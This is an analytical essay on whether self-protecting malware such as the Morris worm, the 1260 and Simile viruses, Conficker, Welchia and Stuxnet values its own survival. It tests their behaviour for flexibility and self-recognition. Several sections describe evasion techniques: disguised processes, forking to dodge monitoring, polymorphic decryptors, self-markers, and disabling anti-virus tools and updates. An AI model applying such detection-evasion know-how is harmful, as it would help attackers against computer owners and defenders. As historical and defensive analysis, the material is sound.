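| Trade-offs | Evidence | Evidence | How far a marker from animal research applies to a machine |
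| Feeling | Not necessary | Necessary on many views | Whether a living body's need to maintain itself could give it a stake without feeling |

Having a goal requires flexibility, because an outcome is a system's goal only if it affects which action the system chooses. Valuing something doesn't require flexibility, since a person who is completely paralysed cannot adapt any behaviour to a threat and may still want very much to live.

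For this reason, failing the flexibility test does not show that a program feels nothing, but it does remove the main reason for suspecting that it feels something. People wonder about worms and viruses because they persist. If that persistence would continue unchanged after it had stopped protecting anything, it is no better a sign of an inner life than the web server's restarts.

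## The Morris worm of 1988: persistence across a network

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. By the next morning it had made machines across the United States too slow to use. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* calls it the first major attack on computers across a whole network. The worm hid itself, got round one obvious way of killing it and came back after people removed it, so it looks like a strong case of a program trying to survive. It is also unusually well documented, because programmers at several universities reconstructed its code within days.

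Two of the fullest analyses are Spafford's *The Internet Worm Program* (1988) and Eichin and Rochlis's *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989). Eichin and Rochlis, of MIT, call the program a virus because it entered computers through processes already running. But it left other programs' files unchanged, so it was a worm in the usual sense.

### How it spread and hid

The worm ran only on Sun 3 workstations and VAX computers with versions of Berkeley Unix. It got in through flaws in two common network services, one for delivering mail and one for looking up users. It also guessed passwords and exploited machines that accepted commands from each other without a password. If one route failed, it tried the next. A short program went in first and fetched the rest of the worm from the machine that had sent it.

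Once running, the worm took the name of the standard Unix command interpreter, which a system manager would expect to see in a list of running programs. It deleted its files from the disk and kept encoded copies in memory. It also turned off the memory dump that a crashing program normally leaves. Every three minutes or so it split into two processes and the older one exited. The new process had a different identification number and no record of past processor use, so a worm that had run for hours looked like a series of short jobs. Spafford points out that the new process also regained normal priority, which Unix lowered for long-running processes.

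Eichin and Rochlis describe these measures under the heading "Self Protection". The measures made a copy harder to notice, but a manager who noticed one could kill it, and the worm left nothing on the disk to start it again. The infection persisted because other machines kept sending new copies. At the MIT Media Lab, a group killed the suspicious processes on Wednesday night and everything seemed normal. They later worked out that the program was arriving by mail. MIT's Statistics Center spent hours clearing its machines, which kept reinfecting one another.

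### How many machines it infected

Most accounts say that the worm infected 6,000 computers. Eichin and Rochlis trace this number to the Thursday night, when two MIT officials told a television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000 were infected. The 60,000 came from a presentation to internet engineers the month before, but the 10% was "a pure guess". Reporters applied that percentage to the whole network, and many then wrote that the worm had hit "at least" 6,000 machines.

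Even an accurate count at MIT would have been a poor guide to other places. Ohio State escaped because every machine the worm could find there was of a type it could not infect. One report said the worm reached most of Stanford's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If so, Stanford alone would account for at least a fifth of the 6,000. Seeley (1989), in *A tour of the worm*, says only "hundreds or thousands", and Spafford says thousands. Thousands is probably right, but there is no good reason to prefer 6,000 to 3,000 or 10,000.

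### The one-in-seven rule

The worm had a mechanism for limiting how many copies ran on a machine. A new copy looked for another copy on the same machine, and if it found one, the two exchanged random numbers and added them. If the total was even, the new copy was to quit, and if it was odd, the older one was. Before quitting, the losing copy gathered the names of machines and users to attack, then tried the obvious passwords and ten words from a built-in list against every account.

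Before looking for other copies, each new copy drew a random number, and with probability 1/7 it skipped the search and went straight on to its other work. It never took part in the thinning afterwards, and Spafford calls such copies "immortal". Both analyses found this rule in the reconstructed code. In a common but slightly different retelling, the worm checked whether a machine already had a copy and ignored every seventh "yes". In the code, the choice was random and came before the check, when the new copy was already running.

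Spafford thinks that the rule was probably there to defeat a decoy. As with the self-markers of viruses, a defender could have imitated the sign that a copy was already present, and every newcomer that lost the exchange would have quit. With the rule, a decoy that always won would still have failed to stop one copy in seven. The chance that at least one of *n* arrivals stays is

1 − (6/7)ⁿ,

which is 54% after five arrivals and 95% after twenty.

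The same rule had a cost on machines with no decoy. Suppose that a new copy arrives every five minutes, or 12 an hour, and that a copy marked to quit takes an hour to do so. (Both figures are invented for illustration.) Of the copies that follow the check, one is always left over, because each exchange removes only one of the two. After the first hour, the average number running after *t* hours is therefore about

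12*t*/7 + 1 + (6/7 × 12).

The three terms are the permanent copies, the one left over from the exchanges, and those waiting to quit.

| Hours | Arrivals | Permanent copies | Left over | Waiting to quit | Total running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 7 | 84 | 12 | 1 | 10 | 23 |
| 14 | 168 | 24 | 1 | 10 | 35 |
| 21 | 252 | 36 | 1 | 10 | 47 |

(Totals were rounded after adding the unrounded terms.) Under the rule, the total keeps rising as long as copies keep arriving, whereas it would otherwise have levelled off at about 13. If each copy needed 4% of the processor's time, the worm would take up the whole processor after about eight hours.

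In reality the arrivals would not have stayed constant, because the permanent copies also infected other machines. Each copy kept a record of the machines it had infected and avoided them, at least for its first twelve hours, but it did not pass this record on to its offspring. Suppose that each permanent copy gets into 14 machines that already have the worm. On average, two of the 14 new copies will be permanent. If each of those also gets into 14 machines, the number of new permanent copies doubles with each generation, even though there are no clean machines left to infect. Growth requires more than seven machines per copy. This simplified model fits Spafford's finding that the worm grew exponentially on some networks.

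Morris could have moved the break-even point by making the exception rarer. At one in a thousand, permanent copies would have built up far more slowly, but a decoy would have stopped almost every newcomer. Any fixed fraction involves this trade-off, and one in seven was far too high for the worm to stay unnoticed.

Other faults made the crowding worse. If several copies reached a clean machine within a few seconds, each checked for an existing copy and found none. One then began answering later arrivals, and the rest became permanent. A copy also became permanent if the exchange took too long, which was more likely on a machine the worm had already slowed. Eichin and Rochlis conclude that the worm allowed multiple infections more often than its designer probably intended, so the share of permanent copies was higher than one in seven. They regard the failure to prevent reinfection as critical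 to the worm's defeat, because the heavy load led people to notice the worm and fight back.

### Foresight and error

On the origin test, the one-in-seven rule reflects Morris's aims. Someone had to anticipate a defender's decoy before any defender had built one, and the worm could not have done that. Spafford concludes that the worm's author designed it to infect as many machines as possible and to be hard to track and stop. The rule's function was therefore to preserve the worm, though in practice it helped get the worm caught.

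The mistake was also Morris's. Spafford thinks the author probably misunderstood how fast the worm would multiply, rather than not caring, since an indifferent author would hardly have included a mechanism to limit growth. He also notes that the delay before a copy quit let several copies work on one machine for a while, which helped the worm spread. This suggests that the author was willing to accept some crowding, but not that he expected machines to stop working.

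The worm seemed somewhat flexible. It changed its method when an attack failed, and it put its targets in random order, so that several copies on one machine would usually try different ones. But Morris had prepared all these alternatives. A simple defence that staff at Purdue University found on the Thursday evening was a better test of the worm's flexibility. On each new machine, the worm first tried to save its program file under the same name, and it used a different name if it could not delete an existing file with that name. The Purdue staff created a directory with the first name. The worm's instructions could not delete a directory and did not treat one as a reason to switch names, so the worm kept trying the blocked name and failing, although it already had another name that would have worked. Eichin and Rochlis point out that it still used up processor time preparing program files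 that it could not save.

The overload is a more important failure of flexibility because it threatened every copy. A copy that wanted to remain on the network, and could tell what was happening, would have had good reason to quit when its machine slowed down. The worm kept track of how long it had been running, but nothing in its code connected a slow machine with a greater risk of discovery. When slowness affected its behaviour, it made copies less likely to quit. The worm therefore fails the flexibility test for survival as a goal, because its protective behaviour continued unchanged after that behaviour had begun to expose it.

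### The programmer and the program as one agent

Perhaps a program should be tested together with its programmer. An article in Communications of the ACM (2020) suggests that the proper counterpart of a microbe is the "programmer-code pair", which might have a kind of joint agency. The article denies that programs intend anything and attributes a computer virus's hostility to its programmer. Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat and its designers similarly.

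Morris adapted the worm before its release. Gene Myers of the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, examined Cornell's mail logs and found tests of the mail attack beginning on 19 October. The tests increased on 29 October, and Myers believed that Morris was trying to send the worm's program files through the mail system. That was bound to fail, because the system was designed to carry only text. The worm released on 2 November used a short program that could be sent as text and then fetch the rest. A new method had replaced one that failed, as the flexibility test requires, but Morris made the change rather than the worm.

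Morris and the worm, considered as a pair, also had an interest in the worm's survival, because Morris had one. According to the appeals court in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate that security on computer networks was inadequate, and he wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. He therefore needed copies to keep running, at least for a while. His interest in their survival was instrumental and would have lapsed once he had made his point. He also did not depend on the worm as a microbe depends on its working parts, since he would have lost only an experiment if every copy had disappeared that night. So the pair had an interest that the program alone lacked, but it was not an interest in the pair's own continued existence.

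By early Thursday morning, the worm's author wanted it stopped, but its copies continued to hide and multiply. At 3:34 a.m., about ten and a half hours after the worm's first recorded activity at Cornell, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list with three steps for stopping it. Seeley's *Tour of the Worm* says that Sudduth was writing on behalf of the worm's author, and quotes the line "Here is the gist of a message I got; I'm sorry." One of the steps dealt with a flaw in the user-lookup service that, as far as Eichin and Rochlis knew, nobody else had yet identified.

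The warning did almost no good. Many sites had shut down their mail to keep the worm out, and a major relay was out of action for most of the crisis. The mail headers that Eichin and Rochlis reproduce show that the message reached MIT's Project Athena just before six on Saturday morning, about 50 hours after Sudduth sent it, though they give the delay as about 26 hours in their text. By then programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue had found the flaws for themselves.

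Morris had no direct way to stop the worm or change what it did after he released it, either. Shoch and Hupp had given their worms a stop packet, but neither analysis of the Morris worm describes anything like it. As far as anyone can tell, the worm also sent him no information. The code contained an instruction to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley after roughly one infection in fifteen, but an error prevented this. Spafford thought the byte might have been meant for a monitoring program or as a trick to cast suspicion on Berkeley.

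One could still use the pair to assign responsibility. Morris was responsible for what the worm did on Thursday even if he wanted it to stop, just as someone who starts a fire and then regrets it is still responsible for the damage. But that doesn't show that the pair was still a single agent. If it had been, its change of purpose should have changed what the copies did. A copy running on Thursday afternoon split, hid and ignored other copies exactly as it would have if Morris had still wanted it to survive.

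## Viruses that change their own code to avoid detection

All copies of the Morris worm ran the same code, so programmers who had taken one apart knew how the rest would behave. Some viruses rewrite part or all of their code each time they spread, so two copies may share almost nothing that a scanner could search for. Such a virus seems to change itself to avoid detection. If so, it isn't obvious what it would be preserving, since its code doesn't stay the same.

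### How scanners find viruses and how viruses vary

A simple virus puts an exact copy of itself into each file it infects, so a scanner can find it by searching every file for a sequence of bytes taken from the virus, called a signature. According to *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses*, a white paper from the anti-virus company Symantec, virus authors first responded by encrypting the virus, which scrambles its code and hides the signature. Scrambled code cannot run, so an encrypted virus also carries a short routine, the decryptor, that unscrambles the rest.

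The simplest encrypted viruses use the same key for every file, according to Virus Bulletin's *Solving the metamorphic puzzle* (2006). Others change the key each time, so the encrypted part looks different in every copy. In both kinds, the decryptor stays the same, so scanners can search for it.

A polymorphic virus gets round this by producing a new decryptor for each infection. One of the earliest was 1260, which Fridrik Skulason analysed in Virus Bulletin (1990). According to Kaspersky's *Year 1990*, Mark Washburn wrote it, starting from a published listing of an older virus called Vienna. When 1260 copied itself, it scattered a random number of useless instructions among the decryptor's working instructions, and sometimes changed the order of the working ones. Skulason found that the longest byte sequence common to all infected files was three bytes, too short for a signature. His analysis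 was published four months before the Flip virus of July 1990, although the Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* names Flip as the first polymorphic virus.

In 1992 a virus author known as Dark Avenger distributed the Mutation Engine, a component that generates new decryptors, with instructions for adding it to a virus. Other authors could use it to make their own viruses polymorphic. By mid-1996 researchers had identified 50 such engines. About 5% of the 8,000 or more known viruses were polymorphic, though Symantec had reports of only 20 polymorphic viruses spreading among users.

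At first, anti-virus researchers wrote a separate detection routine for each polymorphic virus. This was slow, and some engines could generate billions of different decryptors. Researchers then found a method that worked regardless of what the decryptor looked like. Because the virus has to unscramble itself before it can do anything else, the scanner runs the suspect file inside a simulated computer, where it can do no damage, and searches for an ordinary signature once the virus is unscrambled. Some polymorphic viruses did pointless arithmetic to look like ordinary programs, but some scanners treated a program that threw away its own results as more likely to be infected.

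This method works because the body of a polymorphic virus stays constant while its wrapper changes. Perriot, in *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization*, notes that the method reaches its limits with metamorphic viruses, which rewrite the body as well. A metamorphic virus typically translates its code into an intermediate form, edits that, and translates the result back into machine code. The editing code is part of the virus, so it changes too. Simile, a well-known Windows virus that appeared in March 2002, combined metamorphism with a polymorphic decryptor. *Striking Similarites*, by Perriot, Ször and Ferrie, describes both. As a countermeasure, Perriot proposes borrowing methods for simplifying code, which can remove some of what the virus has added.

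### A toy example of variation

A program can evade a scanner by varying its code at random, without responding to being detected. Suppose a harmless program prints the number 12 by adding two positive whole numbers. There are 11 ways to write the sum, from 1 + 11 to 11 + 1, and each new copy uses one chosen at random. Every copy does the same job, but a scanner that looks for "5 + 7" will find only about one copy in 11.

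Suppose the scanner deletes every copy it finds. The surviving copies produce a new generation, and each new copy picks its sum at random, so the scanner again finds one in 11, however many it has already deleted. A program that went through the sums in order would do worse in one respect, because every copy made by a "4 + 8" program would contain "5 + 7", and the scanner would delete them all.

The table compares the random program with two others. In each case, the first generation has the 11 sums in equal shares.

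| How a new copy gets its sum | Deleted in generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Keeps its parent's sum nine times in ten, otherwise picks at random | 9.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Avoids any sum the scanner has found | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |

Only the program that avoids known sums responds to detection. It would need to learn which sums the scanner had found, which is difficult when the scanner has deleted the copies that had them. The program that usually keeps its parent's sum does nearly as well without learning anything, because the copies with safer sums survive. This selection can lead to evolution when copies inherit the variations.

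The 1260 virus and viruses built with the Mutation Engine are like the program that picks at random. They generate a new decryptor at each infection, whether or not anyone has detected the last one. They would do so even on a computer with no scanner, where the variation achieves nothing. Their variation therefore fails the flexibility test, even though its function is clearly to evade scanners.

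Virus writers responded to detection first with encryption and then with polymorphism. Symantec expected them to find ways around the simulated computer too, and a few viruses already resisted it.

Some viruses reacted to anti-virus software while running. Skulason describes a variant of a virus, also called Dark Avenger, that searched each program a user started for a copyright notice naming Vesselin Bontchev, a Bulgarian author of anti-virus software. If it found the notice, it froze the computer, so the anti-virus program seemed to have crashed. But this was a fixed response to a piece of text, and any other program containing the same notice would have triggered it.

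### Programs that refer to their own code

A virus has to get hold of its own code in order to copy it. Usually it can read the code from the file or memory that contains it, but a program can also print its own text without reading it from anywhere. The obvious way to do this is to include a quotation of the whole program inside the program. As Gladychev, in *Computer Viruses*, explains, this leads to an infinite expansion, because the quotation would have to contain a quotation of itself, and so on. The solution is to store part of the text once and use it twice. An instruction in English can do the same:

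Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the quoted part. A program that writes out its own code in this way is called a quine.

The logician Stephen Kleene published a much more general result in 1938. Let run(*e*, *x*) stand for the output of program *e* when its input is *x*. (Textbooks usually write this as φ(*x*), with *e* as a subscript to φ.) Kleene's second recursion theorem states that for any computable function *g* with two inputs, there is a program *e* such that

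run(*e*, *x*) = *g*(*e*, *x*).

For any procedure that takes the text of a program and some other input, there is a program that carries out the procedure on its own text. For example, a procedure that returns the text unchanged gives a quine, and one that counts the letters in the text gives a program that prints its own length.

Bonfante, Kaczmarek and Marion (2006), in *On Abstract Computer Virology from a Recursion-theoretic Perspective*, give a short proof. It relies on a function *S* that stores an input inside a program, so that the program no longer needs to receive it from outside:

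run(*S*(*p*, *y*), *x*) = run(*p*, (*y*, *x*)).

Let *p* be a program that takes *y* and *x* and computes *g*(*S*(*y*, *y*), *x*). Now store *p*'s own text inside *p*, and call the result *e*, so that *e* = *S*(*p*, *p*). Then

run(*e*, *x*) = run(*p*, (*p*, *x*)) = *g*(*S*(*p*, *p*), *x*) = *g*(*e*, *x*).

As in the English example, the same text is both the instruction and the quotation. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) points out that Kleene had essentially constructed a self-reproducing program long before anyone built a computer, and that computer scientists have repeatedly rediscovered how to do it.

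Cohen's teacher Leonard Adleman made the connection with viruses explicit. According to *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017), he used Kleene's theorem to construct a program that counted as a virus under his own definition. Bonfante and colleagues went further and based their definition on the theorem. They begin with a propagation function *B*, which takes a virus *v* and a program *p* and returns *B*(*v*, *p*), the infected form of *p*. A virus with respect to *B* is then any program *v* such that, for every *p* and *x*,

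run(*v*, (*p*, *x*)) = run(*B*(*v*, *p*), *x*).

This means that running the virus on a program and an input gives the same result as running the infected program on that input. The virus *v* runs as a program on the left side of the equation, while on the right side *B* uses it as material to build the infected program. Kleene's theorem implies that at least one virus exists for every computable *B*.

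The definition is very broad, and Bonfante and colleagues acknowledge that it includes programs that hardly anyone would call viruses. For one choice of *B*, which merely packages *v* with *p* as a stored input, every program is a virus, including a calculator. Gladychev objects that *B*(*v*, *p*) doesn't always behave like a real infected program. Suppose a virus adds itself to the end of a program that deletes every file on the system. The infected program deletes the files before it reaches the virus's instructions, so nothing is left to infect. Running the virus by itself would have infected those files. Gladychev therefore describes the virus and the infected program separately. His objection is about how well the definition fits real infections and doesn't affect the theorem.

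### Why self-reference is not self-awareness

*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* calls a virus's copying of its own code "a kind of reflection". In computing, reflection means that a program can handle its own code as data, which is much less than the everyday meaning suggests. Kleene's theorem applies to every general-purpose programming language and covers such self-reference in trivial programs as well as sophisticated ones. Referring to its own code is not enough to make a program self-aware, since even a program that counts its own letters does that.

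Such a program also treats its own text the same way it treats any other text. Suppose someone changes "twice" to "three times" in the quoted part of the English instruction, but not in the part before it. A person who follows the instruction will still print the quoted words, including the change. The result no longer matches the original, but nothing in the procedure checks for this. We know the stored text was meant to be the program's own because we can compare it with the program.

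Some viruses checked their own code and repaired it. Skulason reported that recent members of the Vacsina and Yankee Doodle family, from Bulgaria, contained an error-correcting code that could detect and repair changes of up to 16 bytes, provided that the repair routine was intact. Skulason thought this was probably meant to discourage people from tampering with the virus. Such a virus comes closer to passing the self-model test than a quine does, because it has information about what its code should be and repairs the code when it differs. But computer memory can correct its own errors by similar methods, and few people would call it self-aware. The virus also has no representation of what would happen to it if the damage remained.

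Self-awareness also doesn't require access to one's own code. A person can tell that she is ill or frightened without knowing anything about her DNA, while her cells copy nearly all of it every time they divide. The theorem shows that a program can have a complete description of itself without an endless series of descriptions inside descriptions. This removes one possible objection to self-aware programs, but a program would need much more than its own text to be self-aware.

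### Self-markers as a test of self-recognition

It is useful for a virus to check whether a file already contains a copy before infecting it. The ideal check would test whether the file behaves like an infected one, whatever its code looks like. But Bonfante and colleagues use Rice's theorem to show that no program can always tell whether another program behaves like one infected by a given virus. The theorem rules out only a detector that never makes a mistake. Scanners detect many viruses whose copies all differ, so Marion, one of Bonfante's co-authors, overstated the result when he later concluded in *ERCIM News*, a computing magazine, that such viruses "cannot be detected".

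Virus authors used self-markers so that a virus could recognize files it had already infected. According to Spafford, a marker could be a string of bytes, a feature of the file's directory entry, or a special request to the system that worked only while the virus was in memory. The 1260 virus set the seconds in an infected file's timestamp to 62, which is not a valid time. Its code varied from copy to copy, but the marker had to stay the same so that other copies could find it.

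The old defence of planting the marker on a clean machine is also a good test of whether a virus recognises its own copies, because it changes only the marker. A virus that could recognise its copies would infect a clean file that had the marker, and would leave an infected file alone even if someone had removed the marker. A virus that relies on the marker avoids the clean file and reinfects the infected one.

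A list in the same issue of Virus Bulletin shows that Vienna and another virus, Zero Bug, also set the seconds in a file's timestamp to 62. If 1260 checked only the timestamp, it would have treated files infected by either virus as already infected with 1260.

Psychologists test self-recognition in animals with mirrors. In 1970 Gordon Gallup gave chimpanzees a mirror for ten days, then anaesthetised them and put red dye on an eyebrow ridge and an ear, where they couldn't see it directly. When they woke up, they touched the marks much more often when the mirror was there, but chimpanzees with no previous experience of mirrors did not. The first group had apparently learned that the mirror showed their own bodies and used it to investigate a change. A virus that finds its marker on a clean file doesn't investigate in this way, and it has no other information about its copies that could reveal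 that the marker is misleading.

The mirror test has limits that affect this comparison. Dogs usually fail it, perhaps because they depend more on smell than on sight, so failing does not show that an animal has no sense of itself. Passing is also hard to interpret. Cleaner wrasse, a small fish, have scraped their throats after seeing a mark there in a mirror, and researchers disagree about what this shows. Similarly, the planted marker doesn't prove that a virus has no other way to recognise itself, but we can check by reading the virus's code, which we can't do with a dog.

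Self-recognition also shouldn't have to be infallible. A woman who glimpses someone dressed like her in a shop window may briefly think she is seeing her reflection. She can correct the mistake by moving her arm, whereas the virus can only check for the marker.

The immune system is a closer comparison, because it also uses markers. Most cells in the human body display certain molecules on their surface, and natural killer cells, a type of white blood cell, tend to destroy cells that lack them. Cytomegalovirus, a common biological virus, makes a protein that resembles one of these molecules, which may lead the immune system to misidentify infected cells as healthy and leave them alone.

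The immune system is much better at recognizing the body's own cells than 1260 was at recognizing its own copies. It combines many signals, and many immune cells that react strongly to the body's own molecules die before they mature, so each person's immune system adapts to that person's body. Washburn gave every copy of 1260 the same number to check for. Yet biologists don't think that even a white blood cell has an idea of itself. Immunologists use "self" for what the cells leave alone and "non-self" for what they attack. A computer virus that checks for its own marker recognizes itself in this sense at most.

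### What survives when every copy is different

If a virus is trying to preserve itself, there should be something it is trying to preserve. For a polymorphic virus, the obvious candidate is the body, which stays constant while the wrapper around it changes. This explains how 1260 could remain the same virus even though its infected files shared so little. The explanation doesn't work for a metamorphic virus such as Simile, because its body changes too.

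The code's function stays the same in polymorphic viruses and broadly the same in metamorphic ones, but this alone doesn't show that the same virus survives, because two different viruses can have the same function. Marion explains that infinitely many different programs satisfy any specification of a virus. Two programmers who had never met could write two of them. If a scanner then deleted every copy of one, it would be odd to say that this virus had survived because the other was still spreading.

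Nor do the copies always have exactly the same function. Bonfante and colleagues describe a numbered series of viruses, Gen(1), Gen(2) and so on, in which each produces the next:

run(Gen(*i*), (*p*, *x*)) = Gen(*i* + 1).

The viruses in the series are all different, so each one has a different output and, strictly speaking, computes a different function. They share the rule that leads from one to the next. Saying that they all do the same thing apart from the appearance of their copies requires deciding which differences count as appearance.

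A third possibility is that descent makes them the same, so a virus survives as long as there are copies of copies of it. This view treats the two programmers' viruses as different, and it allows both code and function to change. But it also counts many programs that most people would call new viruses as the same virus. Skulason traced three viruses, including 1260, to the published listing of Vienna, and he knew of two variants of another virus, Cascade, that had arisen from random errors. On this view, Vienna partly survived in 1260, even though Washburn had changed how it looked and added a decryptor.

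Similar puzzles arise about people. Philosophers disagree about whether a person survives through the same body, the same memories or something else, but people cared about staying alive long before anyone had a theory of personal identity. So the fact that a virus changes its code does not prove that it has no self to preserve, but it does make it harder to call the virus's behaviour self-preservation without first saying what that self is.

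Whether the Bulgarian viruses with the error-correcting code were preserving themselves depends on what counts as the self. They belonged to a group of about 50 by the same author, and the viruses in the group reportedly removed infections by older variants. If the self is the particular code, then repairing damaged bytes was self-preservation, and so perhaps was removing a competitor. If the self is the whole line of descent, the newer viruses were destroying part of it. The author simply wanted his new version to replace the old one without anybody else changing it.

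## Conficker and worms written to delete themselves

The programmer who wrote the Bulgarian viruses replaced his old versions by releasing new ones that removed them. Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, let its creators send a new version straight to a machine that already had an old one. Conficker had much stronger defenses against removal than the Morris worm, but one version also deleted itself on a date its creators had chosen. Several other well-known programs carried instructions to stop or delete themselves. If resisting removal were a sign that a program valued its existence, we might expect these programs to resist such instructions too.

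### What Conficker did

Microsoft released a fix for a weakness in Windows on 23 October 2008. About a month later, Conficker began using that weakness to infect computers that didn't have the fix. *Conficker Working Group*, a history that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned from The Rendon Group (2011), explains that the worm's purpose was to build a botnet, a network of infected computers under someone else's control. Every day, each copy generated the same list of 250 internet addresses and tried to contact them for new instructions. The worm's creators could generate the list too and register one of the addresses in advance. Copies accepted only files with the creators' digital signature, which kept rivals from taking over the network.

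Nobody knows exactly how many machines Conficker infected. For *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (2009), Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran of the non-profit institute SRI International registered some of the domain names that infected computers contacted. They counted 4.7 million IP addresses contacting them from the first version, A, and 6.7 million from the second, B. Because many computers change IP addresses, they put active infections at no more than about 1 million for A and 3 million for B. Tom Gaffney of the security company F-Secure estimated 15 million at the peak. Each copy also kept a tally of the machines it had infected, and the tallies for just seven countries came to more than 27 million. Porras and colleagues think this is far too high, probably because a copy could infect the same machine again and count it twice.

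Version C had the most elaborate defences. According to *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009), C stopped Windows from fetching security updates and blocked the machine from reaching security companies' websites. It also deleted the restore points that would have let a user return the system to an earlier state. Once a second, it shut down any running program whose name contained one of 23 pieces of text. Because C chose these programs by name, it would have shut down a harmless program with "hotfix", one of the 23, in its name and missed a removal tool whose name contained none of them.

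Conficker also patched the vulnerability it had used to get in, as malicious programs often do. The patch existed only in the machine's memory. It blocked other attackers but let in other copies of Conficker, which it identified by a particular sequence in their attack. Unlike the 1260 virus, whose self-marker prevented a second infection, Conficker allowed reinfection, probably because this gave its authors another way to deliver new code.

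Virus Bulletin's *Confounded Conficker* (2009) explains that Conficker B's developers went to great lengths to keep Microsoft's removal tool from wiping it out, as the tool had done to earlier programs. A caption in the same article reads "The worm hopes to fool the user", but the differences between versions make clear that the intentions were the developers' and not the worm's.

### How the authors responded to defenders

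This section uses SRI's labels for the versions of Conficker: A, B, B++, C and E. (Microsoft called B++ "C" and C "D".) SRI's *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* describes A and B as the first in a chain of revisions aimed at keeping the epidemic resistant to eradication. Most of the revisions followed a setback.

| Setback | What the authors changed | Version |
|---|---|---|
| The owners of a public file that A used to look up computers' locations took it away | They built the file into the worm | B, December 2008 |
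| Defenders blocked the 250 daily addresses | They added ways to send new code without using the addresses | B++, February 2009 |
| The blocking continued | They raised the daily list to 50,000 addresses and let copies pass files to one another | C, March 2009 |
| Researchers found a flaw in a cryptographic method that B used | They copied the official repair | C, March 2009 |
| C had no means of spreading to new machines | They restored it | E, April 2009 |

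The missing file probably slowed A down. Symantec's *The Downadup Codex* (Downadup is another name for Conficker) calls A's dependence on the file a limiting factor in the worm's success. An alliance of companies, researchers and internet registries, which became known as the Conficker Working Group, blocked the addresses. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how the move to 50,000 addresses forced the group to seek help from more than 100 registries around the world. Each copy of C tried only 500 of the 50,000, so if the worm's authors managed to register a single address, about 1% of copies would try it that day. But those copies could pass a new file on to others, so the defenders had to block every address on the list.

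The cryptographic flaw is good evidence that Conficker's authors adapted the worm, rather than the worm adapting itself. B used a cryptographic method called MD6, which a team led by Ron Rivest of MIT had published only weeks before. Rivest's team corrected an error in it in January 2009, and C contained the identical correction, so someone had been reading the cryptographic literature. Copies of B kept the error unless the authors replaced them.

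Morris lost contact with his worm when he released it, but Conficker's creators stayed in contact with theirs and could adapt it for as long as the connection lasted. The Working Group's blocking then served as a rough experiment on what the worm would do alone. Nearly a million machines moved from version A or B to version C despite the blocking. Millions of others did not, and the copies on them kept using the same method, working through daily lists of addresses that defenders had blocked. Those calls let the defenders keep counting them. *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (Chapman, 2011) reports that the malicious code "lives on" in infected machines although the alliance had cut off the people behind it.

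The numbers are also a reason not to credit this persistence to the worm's defences, since C had the strongest defences and did worst. The Rendon Group reports that C appeared on more than a million internet connections in April 2009 and on 300,000 to 400,000 by early December, while A and B levelled off at around six million. The most likely explanation is that C could not replace the machines it lost, however well it defended the rest. F-Secure (2009) hints at this in suggesting that the worm's authors had made a mistake by removing C's ability to spread. A and B lasted because they could still find new machines and because many owners, especially those with pirated copies of Windows, never cleaned or repaired the old ones.

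### Programs that ended themselves

Conficker had instructions to quit from the start. Conficker A stopped running if it found a Ukrainian keyboard setting, and some analysts suspected that its authors lived in Ukraine and wanted to avoid breaking local law. Conficker B did not have this check, and Porras and colleagues found that it hit Ukraine and Russia harder than A had, so the check seems to have reduced the number of machines A infected. B was the first version to shut down anti-virus programs, and the same researchers report that it also had "significantly more suicide logic" than A. By "suicide" they mean only that a process ends. Conficker C did more of both. It quit if its own file was the wrong size or if somebody ran it under a tool for examining programs, and its installer deleted itself after putting C in place.

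On 7 or 8 April 2009 (accounts differ), E reached machines that already had C. It installed a program for sending spam and a fake anti-virus product that asked for money. Microsoft (2009) warned that E would delete itself on 3 May, and F-Secure gives the same date. The infection continued after that date. F-Secure notes that E left C in place, and Piscitello quotes a Microsoft description in which E deletes its main program but leaves a component that keeps communicating with other infected machines. Both may be describing the same leftover software. The Rendon Group records speculation that the worm's authors had rented the network to criminals for a few weeks, in which case E deleted itself because the rental was over.

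The Welchia worm, also called Nachi, appeared on 18 August 2003 and entered Windows machines through a weakness that the Blaster worm was already using. It shut Blaster down, deleted Blaster's file and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its code contained a message, never displayed, that included the words "2004 will remove myself". F-Secure confirms that Welchia stops working when the computer's clock reaches 2004, and advises users that they can remove it by setting the clock forward. Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004) announced a new version on 12 February 2004. This version removed the Mydoom.A worm, which was programmed to stop spreading that same day.

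Welchia took the date from the infected machine's clock, so setting the clock forward was an easy way to make it delete itself early. Conficker took the date from popular websites so that all its copies would produce the same list of addresses, which its creators needed to stay in contact with the worm. Welchia's author apparently had no such need and did not mind if someone ended the worm early.

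Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, had an expiry date of 24 June 2012 in versions released from June 2009 onward. Liam O Murchu of Symantec explains in Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012) that the code still runs after that date but no longer copies itself to USB sticks, its main way of spreading. Lemos (2012) quotes Roel Schouwenberg, a Kaspersky researcher, who thought the worm's creators had chosen that date as the end of the mission.

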